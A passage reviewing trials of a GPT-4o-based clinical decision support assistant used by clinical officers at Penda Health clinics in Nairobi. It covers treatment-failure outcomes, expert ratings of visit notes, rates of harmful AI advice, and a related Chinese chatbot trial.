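The strongest evidence from working clinics comes from 16 primary care centres run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and are not physicians. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with an AI assistant and 51 to work without it. The assistant, based on GPT-4o, read the officer's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The officer could ignore the advice.

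The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. Family physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in then decided whether treatment had failed. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or a death.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
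| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Neither difference was significant. The adjustment matters because one busy clinic supplied 1,088 patients in the AI group and only 401 in the group without AI. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a plausible range of 13 fewer to one more.

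Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits nevertheless rated the notes from the AI group higher. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high as in the control group, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of about 40,000 visits to the same clinics, also linked a nearly identical tool to fewer diagnostic and treatment errors.

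The Kenyan trial didn't compare a model's answers with a clinician's, so it doesn't directly test raters' preferences between such answers. It does weaken the assumption that text experts rate more highly will lead to noticeably better health. Most patients in primary care recover whatever their notes contain. The trial could reliably detect a benefit only if it at least halved treatment failures, so there may well be a smaller one. Two weeks may also be too short to see the effects of better care for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure.

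Agweyu and colleagues call the assistance safe in their abstract, but say in the discussion that the trial couldn't detect rare severe harms. Experts examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red signal and judged 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the red-signal advice fully in 19.5% of these visits, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officers' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6% of the visits.

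*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate review of records from 2024, in which physicians checked 1,469 visits where officers had asked an earlier version of the assistant for feedback. Almost all the responses agreed with local guidelines, but 115 (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation, most often an unsuitable medicine. Officers followed at least some of the harmful advice in 67 of those 115 visits, though follow-up found no patients injured by it. The assistant also reduced a risk in the officer's original notes in 118 visits, so it may have done more good than harm overall.

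Officers made no changes in response to the assistant in 62% of all visits, yet they followed 58% of its harmful recommendations. This weakens any safety claim that relies on a clinician to catch the model's mistakes. Blinded ratings might record how often harmful recommendations occur, but they can't show which ones a busy clinician will follow.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in China that assigned 2,069 patients to see a specialist with or without first giving their history to a chatbot. The chatbot cut the average consultation from 4.4 to 3.1 minutes, and patients found communication easier. The trial's main outcomes did not include errors or patients' health, so it provides no evidence on whether a preferred answer is safe.

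Measuring deaths and hospital admissions would answer that question more directly, but they are rare in primary care. Simulations based on the Kenyan results suggest that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.
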